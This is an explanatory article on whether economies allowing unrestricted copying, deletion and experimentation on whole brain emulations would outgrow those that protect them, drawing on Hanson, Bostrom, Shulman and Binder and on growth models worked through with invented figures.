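# Would economies that allow unrestricted copying of emulated minds outgrow those that protect them?

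## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and connections, and run the model so that it responds to the world as that person would. Since the 1990s, a few economists and philosophers have studied what would follow if this succeeded, including what would happen if countries set different rules for emulated minds. Some governments might let owners and employers copy these minds, put them to work and delete them freely, while others might protect them. The economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have argued, in different forms, that the permissive countries would grow faster and that the protective ones would eventually give up their rules or lose international influence.

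### What an emulation is

An emulation is a software model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Whoever holds it can copy, pause, speed up or delete it. Early writers called it an "upload", and Hanson later called it an "em". In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared making one to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer can port code without understanding what it does if she understands the language it uses. Similarly, he reasoned, scientists could record each small unit of a brain, along with its internal state and its links to other units. If their model of each unit is good enough, the whole should act like the original, even though nobody yet understands how the brain's larger organisation produces thought.

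In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the inner causes of behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that matches only the outputs a "simulation". Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report having none. The difference matters to an employer, who wants a copied lawyer's judgment to hold up on cases the original never saw.

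Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Eon Systems reported in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that it had linked a simplified model of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, to a simulated body, but the system still lacked learning and most of the fly's behaviour. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and tracing all their connections is far beyond current technology and budgets, according to a 2026 scientific review summarised in Universal-Sci's *Scientists can copy parts of your brain*.

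If human emulations did arrive, their economic importance would come mostly from copying. A human worker takes about two decades to raise and often years more to train, but a copied emulation has the original's skills immediately because they are part of the file. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an employer who trains one emulation for a job and then copies it a million times. Each copy starts out identical to the original, and the two diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson expected the labour market to need time to absorb the copies, because people learn most of what is specific to a job from their colleagues. Still, the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could make hardware to run them, if someone was willing to pay.

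In his account, money and politics would then limit the population. This is why law matters so much here. No government today has to decide whether to let its workforce grow a thousandfold within a year, because nobody could make that happen.

### Lax and protecting economies

A lax economy is a jurisdiction that puts no limits on copying, deleting or modifying emulations or putting them to work, while a protecting economy limits those practices for the sake of the emulations' welfare. Real countries would presumably fall somewhere between. A lax economy could still regulate other things. Hanson told io9, in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, that the most likely regulations in a world of emulations are those that give a jurisdiction a competitive advantage, such as intellectual property rules that encourage innovation, or auctions for city land.

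The case for protection starts from the fact that an emulation acts like the person it came from. It must therefore act as if it feels, and Hanson expected many people to conclude that it does feel. He also saw new opportunities for abuse. Someone could torture an emulation without leaving physical evidence, and a thief who stole a single copy could turn it into millions of slaves.

Emulations could be protected by a copying cap or a welfare standard, and the two affect the size of the workforce differently. A copying cap is a legal limit on how many emulations may exist or how fast people may make them. A welfare standard is a rule on how owners and employers must treat each emulation, such as a guarantee of a minimum income, leisure or protection from deletion. A government could adopt either without the other. It might license a million emulations and let employers work them without rest,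 or guarantee every emulation a comfortable life without limiting their number. A welfare standard raises the cost of each worker but, unlike a cap, lets the workforce grow as fast as people can pay for it.

The two are not fully independent, however. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, pointed out that a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income while permitting unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. The number of copies could double within days. Even if the population doubled only once a month, in an economy that doubled in a year, it would end the year 4,096 times as large with only twice the output to share.

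A state-funded guarantee needs a cap on copying. No cap is needed if whoever creates a copy must pay for its upkeep, because nobody can then make copies faster than they can support them. A minimum wage similarly limits copying without setting a maximum number, because an employer has no reason to make a copy whose work is worth less than the wage.

### How the argument took shape

In a 1994 essay, Hanson thought that governments might forbid uploading or restrict copying, because he expected voters who already feared foreign workers to react far more strongly to competition from "machine-people". Without world government or strong multilateral agreements, he wrote, some country would eventually develop uploads anyway, and a ban would only delay the transition. Even under a world government, people might use cryptography to copy in secret. He thought delay was harmful because supporting technologies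 would keep improving, which would make the eventual change more sudden. If politicians had to act, he preferred that they tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to those who lost out. He expected total wealth to grow more slowly with the tax than without it, but still faster than in a world without uploads.

This claim is only about whether a ban can keep the technology out of the world, not what happens to a country that bans it. Hanson also saw no clear military implications in the transition, apart from its speed and the general risks of change.

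His remark about taxes deserves more attention, because a protecting economy resembles the taxing country more than the banning one. It still has emulations and loses only the output its rules prevent. In a country with no emulations, ordinary human workers would have to compete with copied ones abroad. The gap between economies with and without emulations could therefore be enormous even if the gap between those that protect emulations and those that don't was slight. So an argument that bans fail does not by itself show that welfare standards would fail too.

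Ten years later Bostrom considered what happens to a country that holds back. He was writing about future minds in general, not only emulations, and feared that competition would favour tireless drudges, or systems with no consciousness at all, over beings who spend part of their time on friendship, art and play. He called these beings "eudaemonic" agents, from the Greek word for flourishing. He argued that a single state could favour them at home, but unless its policies also happened to maximise its output, it would face the same competition from other states. States that put output first would outperform the others, which would in the long run become marginal, die out, or have to rescind their policies. He added that this might happen quite soon, because uploads could multiply so fast, and that governments that saw it coming might abandon their policies before anyone had overtaken them.

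Shulman (2010) gave the fullest statement of the point about jurisdictions in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, while replying to an objection. Most of the paper is about "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members willingly accept deletion to further the group's shared aims. Shulman expected these groups to outproduce emulations that cared about their own survival, partly because a manager could save a worker at her freshest, copy her for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. The objection is that a government could forbid this. Shulman granted that national regulation might hold the market back, but doubted that a state could easily enforce it without emulations in its police.

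He replied that a regulating state must compete with other states, and that its rules could impose large economic costs that would affect this competition. With economies doubling in perhaps weeks, a major advantage in productivity or growth could quickly give one nation economic and military dominance over countries that lacked or prohibited self-sacrificing workers. Other nations might abandon their regulations to prevent this. If they did not, the less regulated nation might spread its values as its capabilities increased, including by military means, and a large enough lead could let it disarm the rest. He thought that a society of superorganisms might also accept casualties that other societies would not. He allowed one exception, for a system of global governance strong enough to control the competition. He called such a system a singleton, after Bostrom.

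The passage is less than a page long, and Shulman did not model the competition between jurisdictions. He took the doubling time of weeks from Hanson's work on growth and hedged most of the steps in his argument with "could" or "might". The passage is best read as a sketch of a mechanism whose magnitudes have yet to be estimated.

Hanson returned to this argument in the io9 interview, which he gave while writing his book on emulations. By the reporter's paraphrase, he agreed that minimum wage laws could raise emulations' pay, but said they could put the jurisdictions that enacted them at a competitive disadvantage. He also raised the problem of evasion. The further a legal minimum rose above the market wage, the more eagerly business people would evade it by running hidden copies of themselves, and stopping them might require draconian enforcement. A protecting economy might therefore bear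 the cost of enforcement as well as the cost of the minimum wage itself.

Hanson was blunter in the interview. If most jurisdictions were slow and cautious about the first emulations, he said, the new economy would blossom in the few places that allowed quick adoption of emulation-friendly practices, and those places "would soon dominate the world". This example mainly contrasts quick adopters with slow ones. A country that adopted emulations promptly and protected them from the first day would not be slow, though Hanson might well answer that its protections were unfriendly to the new economy.

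The three men differ on whether any of this is bad. Hanson thought that an upload transition could make almost everyone better off. Bostrom called the loss of eudaemonic policies a tremendous waste of potential. Shulman feared that competition would push emulations towards inhuman values, but hoped that superorganisms might make it easier to enforce treaties. They describe the mechanism in much the same way despite their different hopes, which makes it slightly more credible. But their accounts are not independent, since Bostrom relied on Hanson for the economics of uploading and Shulman relied on both.

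### The premises

None of the three set the argument out formally. Put together from their work, it has four premises:

1. Lax rules raise growth. An economy that lets people copy, delete, modify and work emulations without limit grows faster than one that protects them.
2. The gap persists. The difference in growth rates lasts long enough to make the lax economy many times larger.
3. Relative size becomes control. An economy that is many times larger can buy out, coerce or conquer the smaller one.
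4. Nothing outside the race stops it. No singleton, binding treaty or similar power holds the lax economy back.

The conclusion is that protecting economies end up absorbed or overpowered, or else adopt lax rules themselves.

Hanson and Shulman argue mainly that lax rules raise growth. How true this is depends on the rule. Shulman's superorganisms, for example, consist of volunteers, so a protecting economy could have them too under a welfare standard that forbade only unwilling deletion, but not under a ban on all deletion.

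An economy that protects emulated minds would fall steadily further behind only if protection lowered its growth rate. Economists call this a growth effect, as distinct from a level effect, which makes an economy smaller by a fixed proportion. If protection reduced a country's output by a fifth but left its growth rate unchanged, the country would stay at four fifths of its potential size, and that gap would not make its rival dominant. If protection lowered the growth rate even slightly, the ratio between the two economies would widen for as long as the difference lasted. Shulman wrote of a "productivity or growth advantage" as though either would be enough for dominance. Perhaps either would be if the one-off advantage were large enough, but if the loss from protection is modest, only a growth effect would be enough. A growth effect might also fade if the lax economy's inventions spread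 abroad or if both economies ran into physical limits on growth.

Of the four steps, the one from size to control has received the least argument. Small countries today keep their own laws beside much larger ones, though their relative sizes shift over decades rather than weeks. Hanson observed in 1994 that we can infer little from the cheapness of emulated soldiers about whether attack is cheaper than defence, or about how fast a state can build up its forces relative to its economic growth. Shulman supposed that a large enough lead would settle such questions, but did not estimate how large.

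Bostrom and Shulman both explicitly made an exception for outside restraint, and Hanson's remark about world government and multilateral agreements plays the same role in his essay. All three assumed that national law alone would not be enough.

A government could repeal its protections because it fears falling behind, whereas absorption or conquest would require it to have actually fallen behind. Belief in the argument could therefore make its conclusion come true even if one of its premises were false.

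### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom distinguished two very different ways in which eudaemonic agents could be "outcompeted". In the first, fitter competitors gradually obtain the eudaemonic agents' resources until those agents have none left and become extinct, as usually happens when one organism displaces another in nature. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, and keep what they own, but they make up a steadily declining fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth.

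A protecting economy could fall far behind a lax one in relative size and still grow enormously. Some invented figures, which are not a forecast, illustrate this. Suppose the two economies start out equal in size. The lax one grows at a continuous rate of 0.9 a year, doubling every 0.77 years, and the protecting one grows at 0.7, doubling every 0.99 years. The protecting economy's share of their combined output falls from half to about 12 percent after ten years and below 2 percent after twenty. Yet its own output grows about 1,100-fold in the first ten years and more than a million-fold over the full twenty.

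If a copying cap keeps the number of emulations in a protecting economy growing more slowly than output, the average emulation gets richer every year and keeps the same leisure and safety from deletion. The economy declines only relative to its neighbours. An emulation's welfare depends on its own hardware, income and security, and a neighbouring economy doesn't reduce these merely by being larger. To do so, it would have to outbid the protecting economy for a resource both need, or seize that resource, so the argument depends heavily on whether greater size leads to control.

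Bostrom nonetheless called the shrinking share a disaster, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have put to more meaningful purposes. In a note he conceded that strict enforcement of property rights might confine the destruction to resources the eudaemonic agents had not originally owned. They might even gain some new territory before the more efficient competitors reached the rest. His complaint is about how the rest of the universe is used, so someone could accept it in full while agreeing that the protected emulations themselves come to no harm.

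A nearer version of the same worry is that if protecting economies shrink to a few percent of the whole, nearly all emulations will live under lax rules. Anyone who wanted protection because emulations can suffer has to count those lives too. A government could keep all its promises to its own emulations and still achieve little for emulations in general.

Bostrom also doubted that the milder fate would last, because eudaemonic agents might not be able to stop their competitors from engulfing them and expropriating their property in the long run. Each side could steal from the other, but he expected the more productive side to gain overall. Powerful competitors might take property without invading, by influencing governments to pass laws in their favour.

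## Why would unrestricted copying make an economy grow faster?

Hanson (2012) pointed out in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that factories can make machines quickly but nobody can make people quickly. A worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than the same worker with 500, so a shortage of workers eventually limits what more machines can add. If factories could also make a substitute for people, this limit would disappear. Growth would follow only if someone paid for the copies and if energy, materials and construction kept up.

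### Who would pay for a copy

In 1994 Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who has no particular desire for more people like her to exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thought the lawyer might agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living. That would depend on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it started with, covered some minimum standard of living.

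If wages are well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need money to start with. A lender can pay for its hardware, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still live acceptably. Another copy is worth making as long as the expected wage covers the minimum plus the repayments. Each new lawyer pushes the wage down a little, and copying stops when the wage only just covers those costs.

Emulated lawyers would presumably differ in the lowest wage they would accept. Many might refuse to copy themselves for low pay, but this would not keep wages up, because lenders could finance any number of copies of someone more willing. Hanson concluded that wages would quickly fall to near the lowest that any capable emulation would accept, and that a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of that one person. A few willing emulations would be enough to lower wages this far, provided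 they could not collude to keep them high. Many earlier lawyers would lose their work even as the total number of lawyers rose. Lenders could also finance training in trades that no emulation had yet learned.

Hanson thought wages could stop falling at either of two points. Copying might stop because almost no capable emulation thought a copy worth making at the going wage. Otherwise it would continue until wages reached subsistence, where any further cut would make a worker so much less productive that she could not earn even the lower wage. He expected wages to fall toward subsistence, because lenders would look for the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, whose copies would soon dominate the workforce. But he did not expect emulations to become as poor as possible, because they would keep any leisure that improved their work enough to justify it and lose only "frills".

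Total wealth can rise while wages fall, because a copy that repays its loan produces more than it costs to run. The surplus goes to whoever owns the hardware, loans, land and companies. Hanson argued that ordinary humans who held a broad mix of such assets could stop working and still get richer. Cheap labour also makes new factories more profitable, so owners would have the money to invest and a reason to do so. The result could be a single jump in output or sustained growth, depending on how output responds to investment.

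### When workers become a kind of capital

Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

where Y is yearly output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to capital. If a is one third, doubling both capital and workers doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26 percent.

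Suppose a country invests a share s of its output Y each year, and a share d of its capital K wears out. Its capital then grows at the rate sY/K − d. With a fixed workforce, output per unit of capital (Y/K) falls as machines accumulate, so capital grows more slowly until investment only replaces what wears out. Growth then stops unless technology improves. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* gives the long-run growth rate of output per worker as g/(1 − a), where g is the yearly rate of technological improvement. If a is one third and technology improves by 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent a year. A country that invests more becomes richer, but its long-run growth rate stays the same.

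Now suppose that the workers are emulations and that factories can build the hardware they run on. Investors can buy more machines or more workers, and will keep the two in a profitable proportion. When total capital doubles, machines and workers both double, and so does output. The formula becomes

Y = AK

where K now includes the emulations' hardware and A is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. The growth rate is sA − d, and it does not fall as the economy gets bigger. The economy can grow indefinitely without new inventions, at least until it runs short of something it cannot build. A higher investment share now raises the growth rate permanently.

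In the running example, which uses invented figures and is not a forecast, the lax economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.9 a year, so its output multiplies by about 2.5 every year. Each year it produces 2 units of output per unit of capital, invests 50 percent of that output and loses 10 percent of its capital to wear, which gives 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9.

### What a copying cap does to growth

A strict copying cap fixes the size of the workforce again, so returns to extra capital diminish. Suppose the government in the running example freezes the number of emulations while the economy continues to invest half its output, and ignore the emulations' own hardware, treating it as a negligible part of capital. Growth starts at 0.9 but slows immediately. It stops when output per unit of capital has fallen from 2 to 0.2, because investing half of that only replaces the 10 percent of capital that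 wears out. If a is one third, capital has by then grown about 32-fold and output only about 3.2-fold. The lax economy reaches the same output in about 15 months and continues to grow at the same rate.

A cap could also rise over time. If the government lets the number of emulations grow at a rate n, the economy's long-run growth rate is n plus whatever technical progress adds. With a cap that starts low but rises at 0.9 a year, the economy would be smaller than its unrestricted rival but wouldn't fall further behind each year. Even a generous cap would eventually stop growth if it never rose.

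These results assume that limiting the number of emulations also limits how much work they do. It might not, because emulations can run at different speeds. Hanson assumed that the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. A million emulations running a thousand times faster than humans could then do as much thinking as a billion human workers. A government that limited numbers but not speed might lose little growth, though its emulations would together live through just as many hours of work. The cap would also matter less if other software could do the same jobs.

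### Where Hanson's doubling times come from

Hanson has published two very different kinds of estimate. One comes from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which uses a growth model that covers any machine able to replace human workers, including uploads. Output in the model depends on general technology, ordinary capital, computers and labour, and either humans or machines can supply the labour. While computers are expensive, they mainly help human workers, and wages rise with output. Once a machine worker earns enough to justify its price, investors buy machine workers until the return on them matches the return on other computers. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

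In this later period, the model's growth rate is

(g + cp) / (1 − b − c)

where g is the yearly improvement in general technology and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The exponents b and c measure how strongly output responds to ordinary capital and to computers, with machine workers counted among the computers. Hanson set g at 1 percent, b at 0.5 and c at 0.27. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.35. Output then grows at 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. With only human workers, and otherwise the same figures, it grows at 4.3 percent and doubles every 16 years.

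Hanson also tried other assumptions. The doubling time lengthens to 27 months if human labour keeps a fifth of its former weight, perhaps because customers like being served by real people. It drops below six months if output responds 20 percent more strongly to every input. If technology improves with production experience, growth can accelerate without settling at a steady rate.

Most of the 45 percent comes from the falling price of computers. If p is zero, the same formula gives growth of only about 4.3 percent, even though factories can still build workers, because Hanson assumed diminishing returns even when machines, computers and workers all double together. He considered this conservative, since growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns. The Y = AK formula assumes constant returns, so it needs no fall in prices. On the other hand, Hanson's model has no wear, and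 new capital is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it.

The shorter doubling times in *The Age of Em* are based on a historical pattern. Hanson estimated that the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every 1,000 years, and that the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and nearly 70-fold at the second. Another similar speed-up would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The book suggests a month or so, perhaps less, and *Brain emulation economies* (2015) gives a month or less, with the change taking less than a decade.

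Two past transitions are a weak basis for a forecast, and one such projection already looks wrong. In the paper on machine intelligence, Hanson cited his own extrapolation of historical growth, which had a median prediction that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He warned that the uncertainty was large, and no such change has happened. Emulations would at least provide a mechanism for another jump, but we cannot infer from past transitions how quickly factories could build the hardware.

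### How fast can factories build more factories?

The economist Bryan Caplan rejected the whole range of estimates. Writing on Econlib (2016), he predicted that the world economy would never double in a year, much less in a month, because of too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He did not say which one would limit growth. In the comments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked him what bottleneck no amount of technology could double within a year. Another reader argued that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and connected real estate, and that these could plausibly double monthly. But the mines, chip plants and machine shops would have to double too.

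In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He combined 2017 US government tables of what about 400 industries buy from each other with data on the equipment they hold and how quickly it wears out. He then used a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

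Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time. The table below gives yearly growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. "Emergency" means plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, but still stop for maintenance. "Nonstop" means they never stop, which is a theoretical maximum.

| What the calculation includes | Emergency | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|
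| Free labour, with all output reinvested | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Cost of robots and computers added | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Costlier mining and energy added | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery delays added | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

These rates apply to an economy that has already shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods to grow that fast immediately. Binder estimated that overall production would at first take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

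*The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy as the tightest limit on growth. There is enough oil to build roughly one more copy of today's capital stock, and burning coal on the necessary scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The paper's fourth part calculates a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year with current technology, after removing equipment that serves only human workers, but just 0.48 if the economy ran on today's solar panels. Free energy would raise the 1.15 only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

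Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with an economy that has one kind of capital, which never wears out, and reinvests all its output. If capital yields twice its value each year and is ready immediately, the economy grows at a rate of 2 per year. With a three-month delay before new capital starts work, the rate drops to about 1.4. Making capital ten times as productive would raise the rate to 20 without the delay, but to only about 5.3 with it. Some delays have physical causes, such as concrete setting, furnace linings curing and chip plants learning to produce fewer faulty chips, and an emulation would have to wait for concrete to set even if it thought a thousand times faster than a human.

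Other changes could speed up growth. Today's factories use a lot of equipment because human labour is expensive. If labour were cheap, a 1947-style steel mill, which used more workers and less machinery, could be a better investment. Owners could also do without offices and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the maximum growth rate is between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He considered only methods that industry has already used, but he was less sure of some savings, especially those from short-lived equipment.

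The running example is optimistic by this measure. If the lax economy reinvested everything, it would grow at a rate of 1.9 a year, near the top of Binder's range. Investing half its output, it doubles in about nine months, compared with Binder's 20 months for an economy that reinvests the same share using 2017 production methods.

Doubling in weeks would take technology that nobody yet uses at scale. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a design for a solar power system that needs very little material and lasts only a year. Binder estimated that such a system, together with the factories that build it, could double in ten days to a month. He warned that robots and chips need longer supply chains and might hold the wider economy back. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* used other methods and reached similar figures. It estimated that robots and their factories could replicate about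 once a year with current physical technology, and that very small machines might eventually do so in days or weeks. Known production methods thus reasonably support a doubling time of about a year, while Hanson's estimate of a month depends on inventions that may not arrive.

### Could one scarce input hold everything back?

Several economists think that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on its weakest links. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* argues that what is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth. If machines make manufactured goods very cheap, people will spend more of their income on things machines have not improved, and those things will increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that such weak links would restrain explosive growth.

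Binder replied that his figures measure physical output, which can double every year even if babysitting never gets any cheaper. He also considered whether machines might be unable to do some tasks in production itself. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expected the remaining tasks to be automated by then.

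Physical output is probably the better measure for comparing rival economies, since it determines how many power stations, computers and weapons each can build. An emulation can in principle learn any job a human can do, so a shortage of human labour would no longer limit output, though land, energy and slow physical processes still could.

In most growth models, replacing labour matters a great deal. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* found that a wide range of them predict explosive growth if capital can substitute for labour. The economists Trammell and Korinek concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research alone might not. This supports Hanson's emphasis on the number of workers over new ideas. But models and production tables show only what could happen under their assumptions. Grilo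 (2026) remarked in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly concludes that such growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted, because regulation and physical bottlenecks remain open questions.

### What carries over from AI to emulations

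Power stations and steel mills need the same materials whether AI or emulations run them, so the physical limits are the same for both. Binder's case that AI could do manual work may apply even better to emulations, because they would remember using their hands. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, and an emulation could presumably work such a machine in much the same way.

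Copies of a good crane operator or machinist would do more for growth than copies of the contract lawyer Hanson uses to show how copying would lower wages. Binder's fastest-growing economy employs its workers mainly in construction, machining and assembly, and he considers it irrelevant to the growth rate whether machines can replace lawyers. Hanson emphasised office work, which he guessed in his 2012 talk would make up about 80 percent of emulations' work.

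A company that replaced its human workers with emulations would not need canteens, driver's cabs or office buildings. Other savings would be smaller, because emulations would still have human minds. A company that employed a million of them might need managers and something like a personnel department.

The largest difference is the cost of the workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a million billion operations per second is enough to match a human brain's performance, a central estimate in a range spanning four orders of magnitude. An emulation could need far more computing power than an AI system doing the same job, because it has to reproduce the brain's cells and connections, including many that the job may not require.

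In Binder's technical series, making robots and computing ten times as expensive cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year under emergency operation, although his article says the effect would not be significant. The economy would still double in about 18 months. At Binder's prices, one AI worker's share of a data centre costs about $3,300. If an emulation needed a thousand times as much computing, its hardware would cost about $3.3 million. That is almost 47 years of the $70,000 salary he assumes for a human worker, so a lender would not finance a copy of Hanson's lawyer.

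Replying to comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepted that a thousandfold increase could be a strong drag on growth, but he expected the drag to be short-lived because the cost of running AI keeps falling. Emulations would also benefit from cheaper chips, but less from better-designed software, because makers who had copied a brain without understanding it could not easily simplify the copy.

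One commenter thought that chip production might be the main bottleneck even for AI. Binder doubted this but said he had not investigated it in detail. Chip production would be a greater constraint on emulations if each one needs many more chips than AI does. The first working emulations might then be too expensive to copy in large numbers, and copying would speed up growth only once hardware became cheap enough. Until then, a copying cap would not slow growth if it allowed as many emulations as the available chips could run.

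## How much growth would protecting emulations cost?

When an economy grows by reinvesting its output in more machines and workers, a rule that protects emulations slows growth only if it reduces investment or makes capital less productive. How much protection slows growth therefore depends on which practice a government forbids and whose money it spends.

A copying cap that never rises slows growth more than any other protection, because it eventually stops growth from reinvestment altogether. Welfare standards slow growth less, and some might barely slow it at all. The running example can roughly illustrate their effects, though its figures are invented and are not a forecast. In its lax economy, half of output is invested, each unit of capital produces 2 units of output a year, and a tenth of capital wears out each year, so the economy grows at 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9, or 90% a year.

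### Income and leisure

Suppose a government takes a tenth of all output, which owners would otherwise have invested, and gives it to emulations to spend. Investment falls from 50 to 40 percent of output, and growth falls to 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose instead that the government leaves investment alone but lets every emulation take a fifth of its working time off. If output also falls by a fifth, each unit of capital yields 1.6 instead of 2, and growth is 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.1, also 0.7. A country with both policies grows at 0.4 × 1.6 − 0.1 = 0.54 and doubles its output in about 15 months, compared with nine months for a country with neither.

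Both policies could reduce growth by much less than this. The lax economy invests half its output and consumes the rest. If the government funded its emulations' income by taxing capital owners' luxuries, investment would stay at 50 percent and growth at 0.9. Owners might respond by saving less, so growth would probably fall by between 0 and 0.2.

Leisure lowers growth so much in the example because every machine stops when its operator rests. Emulations could instead work in shifts, with a second emulation taking over the crane while the first is off duty. Keeping every machine staffed would take 25 percent more emulation hardware. If that hardware makes up a tenth of all capital, the country needs only 2.5 percent more capital in total, and growth falls from 0.9 to about 0.88. If it makes up half of all capital, growth falls to about 0.79.

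Giving emulations leisure reduces growth only slightly where they are cheap to run, which is also where unrestricted copying would increase growth the most. Rest that improves their work enough to make up for the lost time would not reduce growth.

### Deleting copies after an hour's work

People work less well when they are tired, distracted or bored, and they do no work while asleep. An employer using the method Shulman described would avoid these losses by copying a worker at her freshest for each short task and then deleting the copy. For a longer job, the worker would first learn what she needed to know, and the employer would then save her again and give each piece of the work to a new copy.

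Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations. He suggested the gain might act like a "one-time flat multiplier" on output. In an economy that grows by reinvesting, any lasting rise in output per unit of capital raises the growth rate as well as the level of output.

In the running example, suppose the lax economy uses this practice to get three times as much work from its emulation hardware, which makes up a tenth of its capital. A protecting economy that bans the practice needs three times as much emulation hardware to do the same work, or a fifth more capital in total, so it grows at about 0.73. If emulation hardware is instead half of the lax economy's capital, the ban doubles the capital needed and growth falls to 0.4. These figures somewhat overstate the loss because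 they leave out employers' ability to switch to other machinery when emulated labour gets more expensive.

The cost also depends on what a law against deletion requires. An employer who used a new copy for each hour of work would end the year with 8,760 retired copies for every job. If each had a right to go on living at full speed, nobody would use this method. Slower emulations should be cheaper to run, but even at a thousandth of normal speed, the retired copies would need about nine times the hardware of one full-speed worker, which is still too much for most jobs. If the law let employers pause finished copies indefinitely, they would pay only for storage. But someone who objects to deletion because it ends a life may not think indefinite storage is much better.

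### Experimenting on copies

Shulman expected larger benefits from experiments. A developer could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them, and use the best performers as templates for the next generation. It would delete the rest to free hardware for new experiments. The developer could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. He considered the ability to discard the failures essential.

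He described this gain as cumulative, because each generation starts from the best of the one before. It could widen the growth gap over time, but by how much depends on what the improved emulations do. If they only get more work out of the same hardware, the gain is limited. In the running example, even free emulation hardware would save the lax economy only a tenth of its capital and raise its growth from 0.9 to about 1.01.

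There is no such ceiling if better minds also design better power stations and steel mills. If their designs raised the output of all capital by 5 percent a year, the lax economy's growth rate would reach about 1.5 after ten years. Other countries could learn to build a better steel mill, but they would find it harder to copy a training method that works only on one particular mind. Shulman thought that some methods would be like this, and that the more of them there were, the greater the cumulative advantage to the group that owned them. So the gains that are hardest to copy may often have a ceiling, although a country with better researchers could also keep inventing things before its neighbours.

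An economy that protects emulations could still run some experiments. It could, for example, try teaching methods on volunteers, who could carry on with their lives afterwards. It would lose mainly the experiments that usually damage their subjects, and we do not know how much those would contribute to growth.

### Superorganisms or contracts?

Deletion on this scale would be easier if the emulations did not mind it, which is why Shulman expected superorganisms to do well. He thought that where wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modestly more productive new lineage could outbid the others for computers.

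Shulman saw two further advantages for a superorganism. First, it could test a saved emulation's loyalties exhaustively, including by examining her software, and then replace each working copy before its values drifted. Second, it could profit from its own improvements without relying on courts. A company that trained a better emulation would have to stop customers from copying her without paying, and they would be unusually tempted to because labour would be such a large part of business costs. A superorganism could limit its own copying, keep its price high and spend the profit on more experiments.

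Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that emulations could easily get most of these gains through property rights, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them, without anyone having to share a superorganism's values. Emulations would have the extra advantage of being able to agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy. They might accept, for example, that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay to live. These terms would favour people who could accept them peacefully, but Hanson thought this would take much less selection than producing devotion to a group.

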